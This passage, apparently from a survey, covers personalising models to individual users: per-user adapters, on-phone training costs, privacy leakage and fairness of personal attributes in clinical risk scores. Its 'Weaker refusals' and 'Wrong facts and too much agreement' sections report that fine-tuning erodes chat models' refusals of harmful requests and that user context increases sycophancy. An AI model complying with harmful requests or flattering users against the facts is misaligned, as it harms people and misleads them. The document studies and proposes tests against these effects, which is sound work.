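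The difficult part is testing the tuned model separately for each patient. To show with 95% confidence that it finds at least 90% of a patient's ventricular beats, a tester would need it to find 29 out of 29, since 0.9²⁹ is just under 5%. For a patient with ten such beats an hour, a doctor would have to label about three hours of ECG, and more if the model missed a beat. A manufacturer could more realistically test the tuning procedure in advance on many patients, including some whose first five minutes of ECG contain no abnormal beats.

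## Language models adapted to one user

Most health monitors need further training to use a patient's labels, but a language model can also take a user's labels as in-context examples in its prompt. In *Can Foundation Models Help Us Achieve Perfect Secrecy?*, Arora and Ré (2023) proposed this as a private alternative to federated learning. In the datasets they used, users had 149 labelled examples on average, with a standard deviation of 191, so many must have had far fewer. Earlier studies had found fine-tuning unstable with so little data. Federated learning avoids this problem by training on many users' data, but attackers can sometimes recover private data from the updates that phones send.

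Arora and Ré instead send a public model to the user's device and put a few of the user's examples in the prompt there. Nothing leaves the device, so the system has what they call perfect secrecy, meaning that using it never makes an adversary more likely to learn something private. The task also stays secret, whereas users in federated learning have to share a task. Arora and Ré acknowledge that fine-tuning the model on the device would be just as private, so their case for in-context examples depends on getting good results from few labels. It also depends on the model fitting on the device, and GPT-3, the largest model they tested, has 175 billion weights and ran only on servers.

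They first tested public models without any user examples, and compared them with published results for federated learning. The table gives accuracy in per cent, with the number of weights in brackets. (The score for questions about a passage measures overlap with the right answer.)

| Task | Public model | Federated model |
|---|---|---|
| Next word in Reddit posts | 13.6 (175 billion) | 13.4 (1 million) |
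| Questions about a passage | 64.1 (175 billion) | 27.1 (67 million) |
| Positive or negative tweets | 80.4 (175 billion) | 69.5 (1 million) |
| Topic of a newsgroup post | 63.4 (110 million) | 51.4 (67 million) |
| Celebrity photographs, two classes | 86.7 (150 million) | 86.6 (22 million) |
| Small photographs, ten classes | 88.2 (150 million) | 98.5 (22 million) |
| Handwritten characters, 62 classes | 22.3 (150 million) | 81.0 (45 million) |

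Arora and Ré count the public models as competitive on six of the seven tasks, including the ten-class photographs, where the public model beat only a federated model trained from scratch (86.9%). The public models were up to 175,000 times larger, but the federated models had no differential privacy, which would have lowered their accuracy.

The public models did badly on tasks that were unlike their training data or needed fine distinctions, and handwriting had both problems. In a smaller test, GPT-3 sorted posts into four topics. Its accuracy fell by 55% when the topics changed from politics, cars, baseball and medicine to four that are easy to confuse, such as general politics and gun politics.

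Arora and Ré then added three or five examples to the prompt for tweets and Reddit posts. The user's own examples consistently worked better than other people's. On tweets, a version of GPT-3 with 125 million weights and examples in its prompt matched a version with 6.7 billion weights and no examples.

Running a large model on a phone was impractical at the time. Arora and Ré estimated that a model with ten billion weights would need a 40 GB download and 200 times as much computation per prediction as a federated model with 100 million. Sun, Zhan and colleagues (2026), in *When Personalization Misleads*, describe adding information about the user to the prompt as the dominant way to personalise today's big assistants, and give the memory features of ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude as examples. These assistants run on servers, so they don't provide the secrecy that Arora and Ré wanted.

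### A separate adapter for each user

Fine-tuning can use a person's whole history, while in-context examples have to fit in the prompt. Researchers mostly compare the two methods on LaMP, a benchmark that pairs each question with the user's past records of the same kind. In one task, the model predicts how many stars a user gave a product from the text of their review. In others, it tags films, sorts news articles, or writes a headline or the title of a scholarly paper as the user would.

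OPPU, which Zhaoxuan Tan and co-authors published in 2024, trains LoRA adapters in two stages. In the first stage, one adapter learns the task from many users' records, and the developer merges it into the model's weights to create a base model for everyone. In the second, each user gets a separate adapter trained only on that person's history, with each past record as one example.

*PerFit* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) compared OPPU with a single adapter shared by all users and with adapters each trained on only one user's data. The tests used a seven-billion-weight version of Llama 2 and about 100 users per task, chosen for their long histories. For headlines, titles and tweets, the score (ROUGE-1) runs from 0 to 1 and measures how many words the output shares with what the user wrote.

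| Task | Measure | One adapter for everyone | One user's data alone | Both stages (OPPU) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| News categories | Accuracy | 78.7% | 59.1% | 81.0% |
| Film tags | Accuracy | 47.8% | 52.8% | 60.0% |
| Product ratings | Average error in stars | 0.223 | 0.183 | 0.179 |
| Headlines | Word overlap | 0.186 | 0.120 | 0.191 |
| Paper titles | Word overlap | 0.476 | 0.489 | 0.519 |
| Rewording tweets | Word overlap | 0.527 | 0.398 | 0.539 |

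Training in both stages gave the best result of the three on every task, much as the blend does in the walking example. Training on one user's data alone did far worse than the shared adapter on news categories, which are largely the same for everybody, but better on film tags and product ratings, where taste matters. The differences for ratings are less certain than they look because that test has only about 110 questions, so an improvement from 0.183 to 0.179 adds up to less than half a star over the whole test.

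### Generating and sharing adapters

A separate adapter for every user takes a lot of storage. OPPU adapts two matrices in each of Llama 2's 32 layers, each measuring 4,096 by 4,096, at rank 8. That makes

64 × 8 × (4,096 + 4,096) ≈ 4.19 million

weights per user. At two bytes each, they fill 8.4 MB, or 8.4 TB for a million users.

Several newer methods train or store less for each person. In *Does Every User Need a Private Lora?*, Sui, Malla and colleagues (2026) compared these methods with their own, LINEUP, on Llama 2.

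| Method | What it does for a new user | Film tags | News categories | Rating error in stars |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shared model | Nothing | 47.0% | 78.3% | 0.221 |
| Retrieval | Adds similar past records to the prompt | 55.2% | 81.7% | 0.216 |
| Per-Pcs | Assembles an adapter from pieces of other users' adapters | 50.3% | no result | 0.217 |
| P2P | Has a second network generate an adapter from the user's profile | 52.1% | 80.4% | 0.215 |
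| MTA | Merges other users' adapters, then tunes one more | 52.6% | no result | 0.204 |
| OPPU | Tunes a whole adapter | 61.9% | 80.1% | 0.181 |
| PerFit | Tunes a small shift in the model's internal signals | 63.2% | 81.8% | 0.172 |
| LINEUP | Selects shared parts and tunes eight numbers | 64.5% | 82.2% | 0.152 |

The three methods that build adapters from other users' data did worse than OPPU on films and ratings. But such rankings depend on who runs the test. Cao, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Retrieval*, used a newer Llama model and found that P2P came much closer to OPPU on films (64.5% against 67.9%) and beat it on ratings. Their own method, which stores a short learned prefix for each user with 1/130 as many weights as an OPPU adapter, tagged 75.1% of films correctly. It had the best or joint best result on every measure they compared, as LINEUP did in its own team's comparison,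 but neither team tested the other's method.

### How much of an adapter is personal

Sui and colleagues designed LINEUP after studying what separate adapters have in common. A user's adapter adds an update D = BA to each frozen matrix. They measured the size of an update by its energy, the sum of its squared entries. From other users' updates they calculated the 32 directions, out of a possible 4,096, that captured the most energy, and made them the columns of a matrix Q. The share of a new user's update that lies in those directions is

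‖QᵀD‖² / ‖D‖².

Across four tasks, this share averaged between 54% and 68%. Random directions would capture only 32/4,096, or 0.8%.

Two users can need the same direction in opposite amounts, as a harsh and a generous reviewer do on a scale of strictness. The amount is personal even though the direction is shared, so it would be wrong to conclude that more than half of each adapter is impersonal.

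Much of the overlap between users' updates also has little to do with the individual users. Sui and colleagues shuffled the training examples among invented users and trained an adapter for each one. The 32 directions from these adapters still captured 38% to 54% of the energy in real users' updates, so any adapter trained on such data apparently changes the model in some of the same ways. Directions from real users captured 14 to 21 percentage points more, and only that difference comes from keeping each person's records together. A small change to the weights can also affect accuracy more than a large one, so energy doesn't measure usefulness. The energy outside the 32 directions may be partly noise from training on few examples.

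Sui and colleagues measured how strengthening each of eight shared directions would change the model's error. The same direction could help a user on one question and hurt on the next. On films, 83% of the variation in these effects was between questions from the same user, and 17% was between users. On news, the split was 61% to 39%. OPPU applies the same adapter to all of a user's questions, which looks like a weakness.

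LINEUP therefore chooses its changes anew for each question. It has a bank of 32 small updates learned from other users. It uses the new user's history to narrow the bank to a shortlist, then uses the question to determine how to mix four updates from that shortlist. Eight numbers per user control further shared corrections. A formula learned from other users sets the starting values of these numbers from the new user's history, and training on the new user's data adjusts only these numbers.

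| Version | Accuracy on film tags |
|---|---|
| Shared model | 47.0% |
| Bank with a random shortlist for each user | 49.7% |
| Bank with a shortlist based on the user's history | 63.4% |
| The same, plus the eight numbers at their starting values | 63.9% |
| The same, with the eight numbers tuned | 64.5% |

LINEUP tunes only eight numbers per user and was more accurate than OPPU, which tunes 4.19 million, but this tuning contributed very little of the accuracy. Before any training on the user's data, LINEUP's bank of shared updates already reached 63.4%, compared with 61.9% for OPPU. Most of the gain came from using the user's history to choose which shared updates to apply. This fits the linear model that Thaker and colleagues analysed, in which other people's data supply the useful features and each user's labels only have to determine a few numbers. For 1,024 users, LINEUP needs about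 151 MB, nearly all of it for the shared parts, while OPPU needs 8.6 GB.

### Fine-tuning or retrieval

In retrieval, a search program finds the past records most similar to the new question and puts them in the prompt as in-context examples. *Fine-Tuning a 3B-Parameter LLM on a Smartphone* compares retrieval with an adapter trained on other users' records, which has learned the task but nothing about the person. The table gives accuracy in per cent.

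| Task | Untrained model | Four retrieved records | Task adapter | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Film tags | 13.6 | 27.8 | 46.8 | 54.7 |
| News categories | 25.6 | 54.2 | 64.6 | 74.1 |
| Product ratings | 43.7 | 64.8 | 71.2 | 78.4 |
| Which of two papers the user cited | 50.0 | 54.9 | 53.6 | 71.6 |

A task adapter trained on other people's data helped more than retrieving four of the user's own records, except for citations, where only the user's past papers hold any clue to the answer. Combining the two methods worked best on all seven tasks in the study.

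A personal adapter on top of these added much less. On films, adapters trained on a server did about as well as the phone-trained ones described earlier, with gains of 12.7 points over all questions and 3.0 when every user counted equally. (Both the task adapter and the personal one had a retrieved record in the prompt.) On news, the gain over all questions was 0.6 points, and scores for tweets and paper titles fell slightly. When the researchers trained each user's adapter on someone else's film history, the gains were 1.2 and 1.0 points, so when users counted equally, about a third of the benefit came from extra training on anyone's records.

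The gain depended heavily on the length of the history. When the researchers grouped users by length, those with fewer than 100 records gained between 0 and 4 points on average, while the eight people with 100 or more gained 17. These were the phone-trained adapters, whose average gain over all 100 users was 2.7 points, so those eight people supplied

(8 × 17)/(100 × 2.7) ≈ 50%

of the total. Eight people are too few to fix a threshold, but a developer whose users have a few dozen records each can expect little from personal adapters beyond what retrieval already gives.

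Shared parts help most when a user's history is very short. Sui and colleagues tested news categorization with one past record per user. LINEUP reached 80.6%, compared with 79.3% for OPPU and 78.3% for the shared model. LINEUP's 2.3-point gain over the shared model was more than half of its total improvement.

Combining a personal adapter with retrieval can also reduce accuracy. In the *Beyond Retrieval* experiments, adding retrieved records to OPPU raised accuracy on news from 79.4% to 80.9% but lowered it on films from 67.9% to 54.2%. The same records improved Per-Pcs on films, so they did not cause the drop on their own. A developer should therefore test the combination before using it.

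All these comparisons used models with three to eight billion weights. Current large models handle long prompts far better, so fine-tuning probably requires more records to be worthwhile with them.

### What training on a phone costs

The second stage of OPPU needs only data already on the user's phone. The smartphone study tested this stage on an iPhone 17 Pro with SmolLM3, a model with three billion weights. To save memory, the researchers stored each frozen weight in four bits and had the phone recalculate intermediate results instead of keeping them. Training on examples of 1,024 tokens (words or pieces of words) then took 4.1 GB of memory, within the roughly 6 GB that iOS allows one app. A model with eight billion weights ran out of memory at 512 tokens, and nearly all the product reviews in the study were too long for that model.

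Time and energy grew in proportion to the amount of text, at about 0.011 seconds and 0.04 joules per token, and the phone went through each history three times. Short film histories took minutes, but long histories of product reviews took hours:

| Reviews in the history | Time on battery | Share of a full charge |
|---|---|---|
| 405 | 1.7 hours | 47% |
| 550 | 3.1 hours | 80% |
| 987 | battery empty after 3.6 hours, 55% complete | 93% |

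Training slowed to about half its initial speed as the phone heated up, with most of the slowdown happening within minutes. Pausing to let the phone cool only made the whole run longer. iOS cuts off access to the graphics processor within seconds if the user switches to another app, so for now the training app has to stay open with the screen on. Ideally, a phone would train overnight while charging.

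Repairing a faulty routine in Apple's MLX library made training 1.47 times faster and reduced energy use by a third. Adapting only the last 24 of the model's 36 layers increased speed by another 34% to 45% but lowered accuracy on films by about one point.

### Weaker refusals

Companies train chat models to refuse harmful requests, and fine-tuning on harmless data can undo some of that training. In *Harmfulness Remains Linearly Decodable While Refusal Behavior Degrades under Benign Fine-Tuning*, Cao, Lyu and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned eight chat models on five harmless public datasets, producing 138 versions. They tested each version on 288 harmful requests. In 84 versions, the share of requests the model complied with rose by at least 10 percentage points.

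The effect of fine-tuning on refusals depended heavily on the kind of data. In the seven models of the main experiment, training on general instructions with helpful answers weakened refusals in 54 of 63 adapters. Training on mathematics problems or medical exam questions did so in only 3 of 42, and those 3 were all for one model trained on mathematics. But training on narrow tasks isn't always safe. *Unforgotten Safety* (2025) reports that two older models, Llama 2 and Mistral, gave more unsafe answers after training on the same mathematics problems.

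An adapter that predicts star ratings resembles the narrow tasks. One that drafts emails or answers questions the way its user likes is closer to general instructions, and probably riskier. A small personal dataset may be enough to cause harm. Cao and colleagues used 1,600 examples, but in the runs that ended with weaker refusals, 9 of the final 22 points of weakening had typically appeared within the first 200, not far above the 149 that Arora and Ré's users had. The size of the effect for personal adapters is uncertain, because Cao and colleagues used a learning rate 20 times the one in the smartphone study and none of their datasets came from a single person.

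The fine-tuned models still distinguished harmful from harmless requests internally. A simple classifier trained on the original model's internal signals could separate the two in all 138 versions, using the signals at the end of the request. At the last position before the answer, the gap between them had shrunk to a median of 38% of its original size in the versions with weaker refusals, and to 87% in the others. A repair might therefore only need to restore the link between recognising harm and refusing.

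Testing whether a personal model refuses harmful requests requires no labels from the user, because the same requests can be used for everyone's model. Suppose an acceptance gate sends 50 harmful requests to each personal model, has a second model judge the answers, and rejects any personal model that complies with three or more. If the requests are treated as independent, the gate would reject 92% of models that comply with 11% of such requests, and would wrongly reject about 1% of models that comply with only 1%. This test is far smaller than one that confirms a modest gain in accuracy, which needs hundreds of labels.

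### Wrong facts and too much agreement

Information about a user can also make a model's factual answers worse. Sun and colleagues tested this with small language models as learners and larger ones as teachers. They chose 100 questions that the learners couldn't answer alone, let each learner discuss them with a teacher, and then asked the learner for a final answer. When the teacher's prompt included parts of a user's history, the learners' answers were 10.5% less accurate on average across eight teacher-learner pairs.

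Sun and colleagues think personal information shifts the model's internal signals in directions that overlap with those for facts. An adapter shifts the same signals and could have the same effect, but this experiment changed only the prompt. The experiment also used models as learners, and people may be better at noticing a wrong answer.

The evidence on sycophancy, a model's tendency to agree with its user when it shouldn't, also comes from prompts. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (2026) reports that adding a matching profile of the user just before the question increased inappropriate agreement by 7.0 percentage points across 14 models. *Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs* (2025) also links stored profiles to more agreement, though not in Llama 4 Scout, perhaps because it wrote poor profiles. Context about the user didn't increase agreement in GPT-5.1.

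Whether a personally fine-tuned model learns to agree with its user probably depends largely on the training labels. People may give higher ratings to answers that confirm their views, and an adapter trained on the answers a user liked would then learn to agree with that user. An adapter trained on the user's film tags has much less opportunity to learn this. A developer could test for the effect by asking the base model and the personal model the same factual questions, with and without a wrong opinion from the user in the prompt.

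### Recovering private data from an adapter

Language models sometimes repeat passages from their training data word for word, and an adapter trained on someone's messages might do the same. *How Much Can a LoRA Adapter Memorize?* (2026) points out that the amount of information an adapter can hold limits what it can expose. The size of the file gives a rough upper limit. Five hundred messages of 100 characters each take up about 50 KB, so an 8.4 MB adapter has room for all of them many times over. LINEUP's eight numbers take up 16 bytes, enough for a short phrase at most. (Its shared bank is much larger, and could hold text from the users whose data trained it.)

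Adapters leak much less than the upper limit, and the amount depends on the tuning method. *Leaner Training, Lower Leakage* (2025) finds lower leakage with LoRA, and cites earlier work in which tuning only the last layer led to the most memorisation. Last-layer tuning may therefore be a poor choice for private text. The earlier work used a test that tends to miss memorised data, so the true risks could be higher for every method.

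According to *Beyond Data Privacy* (2025), methods for extracting text from fine-tuned models often assume access to the weights both before and after tuning. If the base model is public, someone who steals the adapter has both. The adapter's weights alone can also reveal information about the training data. In *W2T* (2026), a simple classifier used them to predict properties of the data, such as the facial features in a set of photographs, but it didn't recover any of the actual examples.

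An attack on personal models of people's movements worked without access to the models' weights. In *Preserving Privacy in Personalized Models for Distributed Mobile Services*, Atrey, Shenoy and Jensen (2021) fine-tuned a general model on each person's location history on a university campus to predict where that person would go next. They assumed that the company running the service could query the model and see its confidence in each place. The company could then work backwards from a predicted place to infer where the person had been before. The right place was among its three best guesses in up to 78% of cases.

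On a personal model, the attack reveals who visited a hospital, while on a general model it might reveal only that somebody did. Atrey and colleagues reduced the leakage by up to 75% by rescaling the confidence values in the model's output. Keeping the model's file secret would not have helped, because the attack used only the model's answers.

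## Clinical risk scores and who gains from giving personal data

People who give a model sensitive data take a risk, and they usually expect more accurate answers in return. Researchers can check whether accuracy improves by studying clinical risk scores, many of which use personal attributes. For example, a stroke score uses the patient's sex, a COVID-19 mortality score uses HIV status, and an HIV risk score uses information about sexual practices.

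A developer can personalize a clinical risk score by training one model on many patients' records, with a personal attribute as an extra input. A new patient supplies no labelled examples, so this is not fine-tuning on one person's data. But researchers studying these scores have developed a test for whether people who share personal data get a better model in return, and a developer can apply the same test to a fine-tuned model.

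### Two conditions for fair use

Suriyakumar, Ghassemi and Ustun (2022), in *When Personalization Harms Performance*, compare a personalised model with a generic one trained on the same records without the attributes. They set two conditions for the fair use of an attribute, which must hold for every group:

- **Rationality:** the group's error rate with the personalised model is no higher than with the generic model.
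- **Envy-freeness:** the group's error rate is no higher than it would be if its members reported another group's attributes.

If both conditions hold, patients get the best expected accuracy by telling the truth. If the first fails for a group, its members would do better to withhold the information, and if the second fails, they would do better to lie. Checking both conditions takes only one extra model, the generic one.

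In one example, a model predicts which of 1,152 patients have obstructive sleep apnoea, a disorder in which the airway repeatedly closes during sleep.

| Group | Patients | Error of generic model | Error with age and sex added |
|---|---|---|---|
| Women under 30 | 48 | 38.1% | 26.8% |
| Men under 30 | 49 | 23.9% | 26.7% |
| Women 30 to 60 | 304 | 30.3% | 29.1% |
| Men 30 to 60 | 447 | 15.4% | 15.2% |
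| Women over 60 | 123 | 19.3% | 21.9% |
| Men over 60 | 181 | 11.0% | 8.2% |
| All | 1,152 | 20.4% | 19.4% |

Adding age and sex made the model more accurate overall but less accurate for young men and older women. The losses amounted to only about one and three patients, respectively, and the table shows errors on the training data. After correcting for imbalances between the groups, Suriyakumar and colleagues found that adding age and sex to the same kind of model raised the test error by 1.0 point overall and by 9.6 points for the worst-affected group. On at least four of six clinical datasets, the standard way of adding attributes violated a fair-use condition for at least one group by a statistically significant margin.

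### How a better average can hide a harmed group

Training minimises the average error, so it can make a model worse for a small group if larger groups gain more. An invented example shows how:

| Group | Patients | How many are ill | Errors of generic model | Errors of personalised model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Young women | 24 | none | 0 | 24 |
| Young men | 25 | all | 25 | 0 |
| Older women | 25 | all | 25 | 0 |
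| Older men | 27 | none | 0 | 0 |

The generic model has no other information, so it makes the fewest errors, 50, by predicting that everyone is healthy. The personalised model gives every patient a score of c, adds a for women and b for young people, and predicts illness if the total is above zero. Its predictions for older men are right only if c is zero or less, and those for older women and young men are right only if a + c and b + c are above zero. But then a + b + c must also be above zero, so the model predicts that all the young women are ill. It has to be wrong about one of the four groups, and it makes the fewest errors when that group is the young women, because they are the smallest.

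Adding a term for the combination "young and female" would solve this. A separate model for each group would too, but each model would have fewer patients to learn from. Separate models for intensive-care records grouped by age and HIV status reduced the overall error by 0.4 points but raised it by 23.3 points for the worst-affected group.

### Better predictions with worse explanations

Doctors often want to know why a model made a prediction. An explanation method scores each input by its importance to the prediction. There are two common ways to test these scores: keeping only the highest-scoring inputs should leave the prediction the same, and removing them should change it.

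*When Machine Learning Gets Personal* (Cornelis, Bernárdez and colleagues, 2025) proves that personal data can change the quality of a model's explanations without changing its accuracy. Suppose that patients are ill whenever two test results add up to more than zero, and that each result is equally likely to be anywhere between −½ and ½. A generic model that adds the results is always right. A personalised model that also receives an attribute equal to 1 for exactly those patients who are ill is always right too. Its explanation is better because keeping only the most important input never changes its predictions, while doing the same to the generic model changes the prediction for a quarter of patients.

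Adding data can also make explanations worse. If X-ray findings already identify every case of pneumonia, adding a white blood cell count doesn't change the predictions, but the explanation method may split the importance between the two, which makes it less clear what the prediction depends on.

Cornelis and colleagues then added age and race to a model that predicts whether a patient will stay in intensive care for more than three days. The table gives the improvement on test patients in percentage points, with losses as negative numbers.

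| Group | Patients | Predictions | Explanations (keeping key inputs) | Explanations (removing key inputs) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| White, over 45 | 8,443 | 0.6 | 0.5 | −2.3 |
| White, 18 to 45 | 1,146 | 0.4 | 2.4 | 4.9 |
| Non-white, over 45 | 3,052 | −0.3 | 0.3 | −0.2 |
| Non-white, 18 to 45 | 696 | −2.2 | 0.7 | 5.6 |

Older white patients got better predictions but, by one measure, worse explanations, while the reverse was true for younger non-white patients. A developer who checked only accuracy would have missed the differences in explanation quality.

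### Too few people to detect harm

The loss of 2.2 points for younger non-white patients could be due to chance, because it amounts to only 15 more wrong predictions among 696 patients. If the two models disagreed on a tenth of these patients, the difference in their number of wrong predictions would have a standard deviation of about eight from chance alone. With four groups of this size, chance would make at least one group appear to lose 15 or more correct predictions about one time in seven.

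Monteiro Paes, Long and colleagues (2022), in *On the Epistemic Limits of Personalized Prediction*, worked out a limit on how reliable any such test can be, and Cornelis and colleagues extended it. Suppose that there are d groups of m people each, and that a test has to distinguish between two possibilities: no group is harmed, or one unknown group's error rate has risen by ε. The test's error is the average of its false-alarm rate and its rate of missed harm, so guessing gives 50%. For yes-or-no predictions, no test can guarantee an error below

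½ − √((1 + ε²)^m − 1) / (4√d).

This limit rises with the number of groups, because the harm could be in any of them, and falls with the number of people in each group. For the intensive-care model, Cornelis and colleagues set ε at 0.2 percentage points. With the four group sizes in the table, the limit is 48.5%, so the best possible test is hardly better than guessing.

That figure assumes the hardest case, in which exactly one of the two models is right for each patient. Real models agree about most patients. If they disagree on a share q of patients, ε²/q replaces ε² in the formula. When q is 10%, the limit for the intensive-care model is still 45%.

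The formula also gives the smallest number of people needed to lower the limit to 25%. The table shows this number for a loss of one percentage point and groups of equal size.

| Yes-or-no attributes | Groups | People needed if the models always disagree | People needed if they disagree on 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 22,000 | 2,200 |
| 3 | 8 | 180,000 | 18,000 |
| 5 | 32 | 1.1 million | 110,000 |
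| 10 | 1,024 | 71 million | 7.1 million |
| 17 | 131,072 | 15 billion | 1.5 billion |

In the hardest case, a test with 17 attributes would need more people than are alive. Detecting a five-point loss takes about 25 times fewer people than detecting a one-point loss. These are minimums, and a real test may need more. Monteiro Paes and colleagues suggest a rule of thumb that each group should have more people than there are groups. This is also only a minimum, since eight groups of nine people would satisfy it but be almost useless for detecting a one-point loss.

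A large measured gain doesn't guarantee a reliable test. When Cornelis and colleagues predicted the length of stay in days, the largest apparent gain was in one of the explanation measures, where the limit was above 40%. The gain in prediction was far smaller, but the limit there was below 5%. (A low limit doesn't prove that a test works, and this one relies on a loose approximation.)

### Dropping the attribute or letting people withhold it

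A developer who finds that a group is harmed can give that group the generic model's predictions instead. Suriyakumar and colleagues considered this for a model that predicts which critically ill patients on dialysis for acute kidney injury will die. The table gives test error rates in per cent, calculated from their published gains.

| Group | Generic model | Sex and race added | Trained on this group alone |
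|---|---|---|---|
| Black women | 59.0 | 55.5 | 25.9 |
| White women | 23.9 | 21.9 | 21.9 |
| Other women | 27.0 | 20.4 | 17.9 |
| Black men | 26.7 | 29.4 | 11.1 |
| White men | 30.0 | 21.9 | 26.3 |
| Other men | 23.4 | 25.3 | 22.1 |

Adding sex and race to the model harmed Black men and men in the "other" group. Men in the "other" group would have got more accurate predictions by reporting any other race. Using the generic model for these two groups removes the harm, and a model trained on the group alone did better still for four of the six groups. But the test set had only about 410 patients, so some groups must have been small, and picking the best of three models on the same patients exaggerates the gain. A hospital that drops race from the model still has to record it to check how well the model works for each group.

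Joren, Nagpal and colleagues (2023), in *Participatory Personalization in Classification*, propose letting patients decide. Their systems show patients how much an attribute should improve predictions for people like them, and patients who decline get the generic model. The system offers an option only if a statistical test on validation data shows a gain. In one example, which predicts deaths in intensive care, HIV-positive patients over 30 learn that giving their age should reduce errors by 21.5%. Those under 30 would gain nothing, so the system has no option for them to report it. (The choice can itself reveal something, since an HIV-positive patient who gives no age is more likely to be under 30.)

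On the sleep apnoea data, letting people opt out reduced the error from 29.1% to only 28.9%. Choosing among several models for each group reduced it to 24.1%, so most of the improvement came from better models. The opt-out also shows when there is no reason to ask for personal data. For 120,641 lung cancer patients, the simplest system asked for neither age nor sex, because no group reliably gained from giving them.

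When Joren and colleagues guessed the attributes that patients withheld, predictions for at least one group were significantly worse than the generic model's on five of six datasets. Their own systems can also harm a group because they rely on estimated gains, and two of the three versions did so on one dataset. The experiments also assumed that patients share data whenever it improves accuracy, which real patients may not do.

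### When the group is one person

A confirmed gain for a group doesn't mean every member gains. Suriyakumar and colleagues write that fair use "is not an individual-level guarantee". In the sleep apnoea example, the personalised model made about four fewer errors among the 304 women aged 30 to 60. It could have corrected four errors and introduced none, or corrected 34 and introduced 30. The researchers recommend telling people how much personalisation changes individual predictions, as well as the average gain.

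Both conditions apply to personal fine-tuning if each user counts as a group. The first then requires the personalised model to be at least as accurate for the user as the base model. The second requires that no other user's personalised model would work better for that user, which a developer can check by swapping models between users, as Kaifosh and Reardon did with the wristband. Because each group has only one person, other people's gains can't hide that person's loss. The result is still an average over the person's examples, and it may stop being true if the person changes.

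When a model is fine-tuned for one person, all the labels have to come from that person. A hospital can test a risk score for older women on thousands of older women and use the result for one who arrives tomorrow. But a patient in intensive care supplies only one label for that stay, survival or death, and it comes too late to use. A developer can test the conditions for one person only when the task recurs, as speech and typing do. Joren and colleagues likewise suggest that gains could be estimated in speech recognition, where each person provides several observations.

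Each user also counts as a separate group. Suppose a developer wants to rule out a five-point loss for any of 1,000 users, and the two models disagree on 15% of cases. For a limit of 25%, the formula requires at least 420 held-out labels from each user, close to the 460 needed to confirm one user's five-point gain under the usual standard. With a million users, it requires about 840 from each.

*HB-PVI* (2026) reports no success in predicting who would be harmed in activity recognition, though such predictions could reduce the number of labels needed. After ten labelled examples, a participant's gain was almost uncorrelated with the base model's accuracy for that person (−0.06), whereas with the wristband, people with high error rates tended to gain most. For all four ways of adapting the model, the predictions of harm were less accurate than assigning everyone the average risk.
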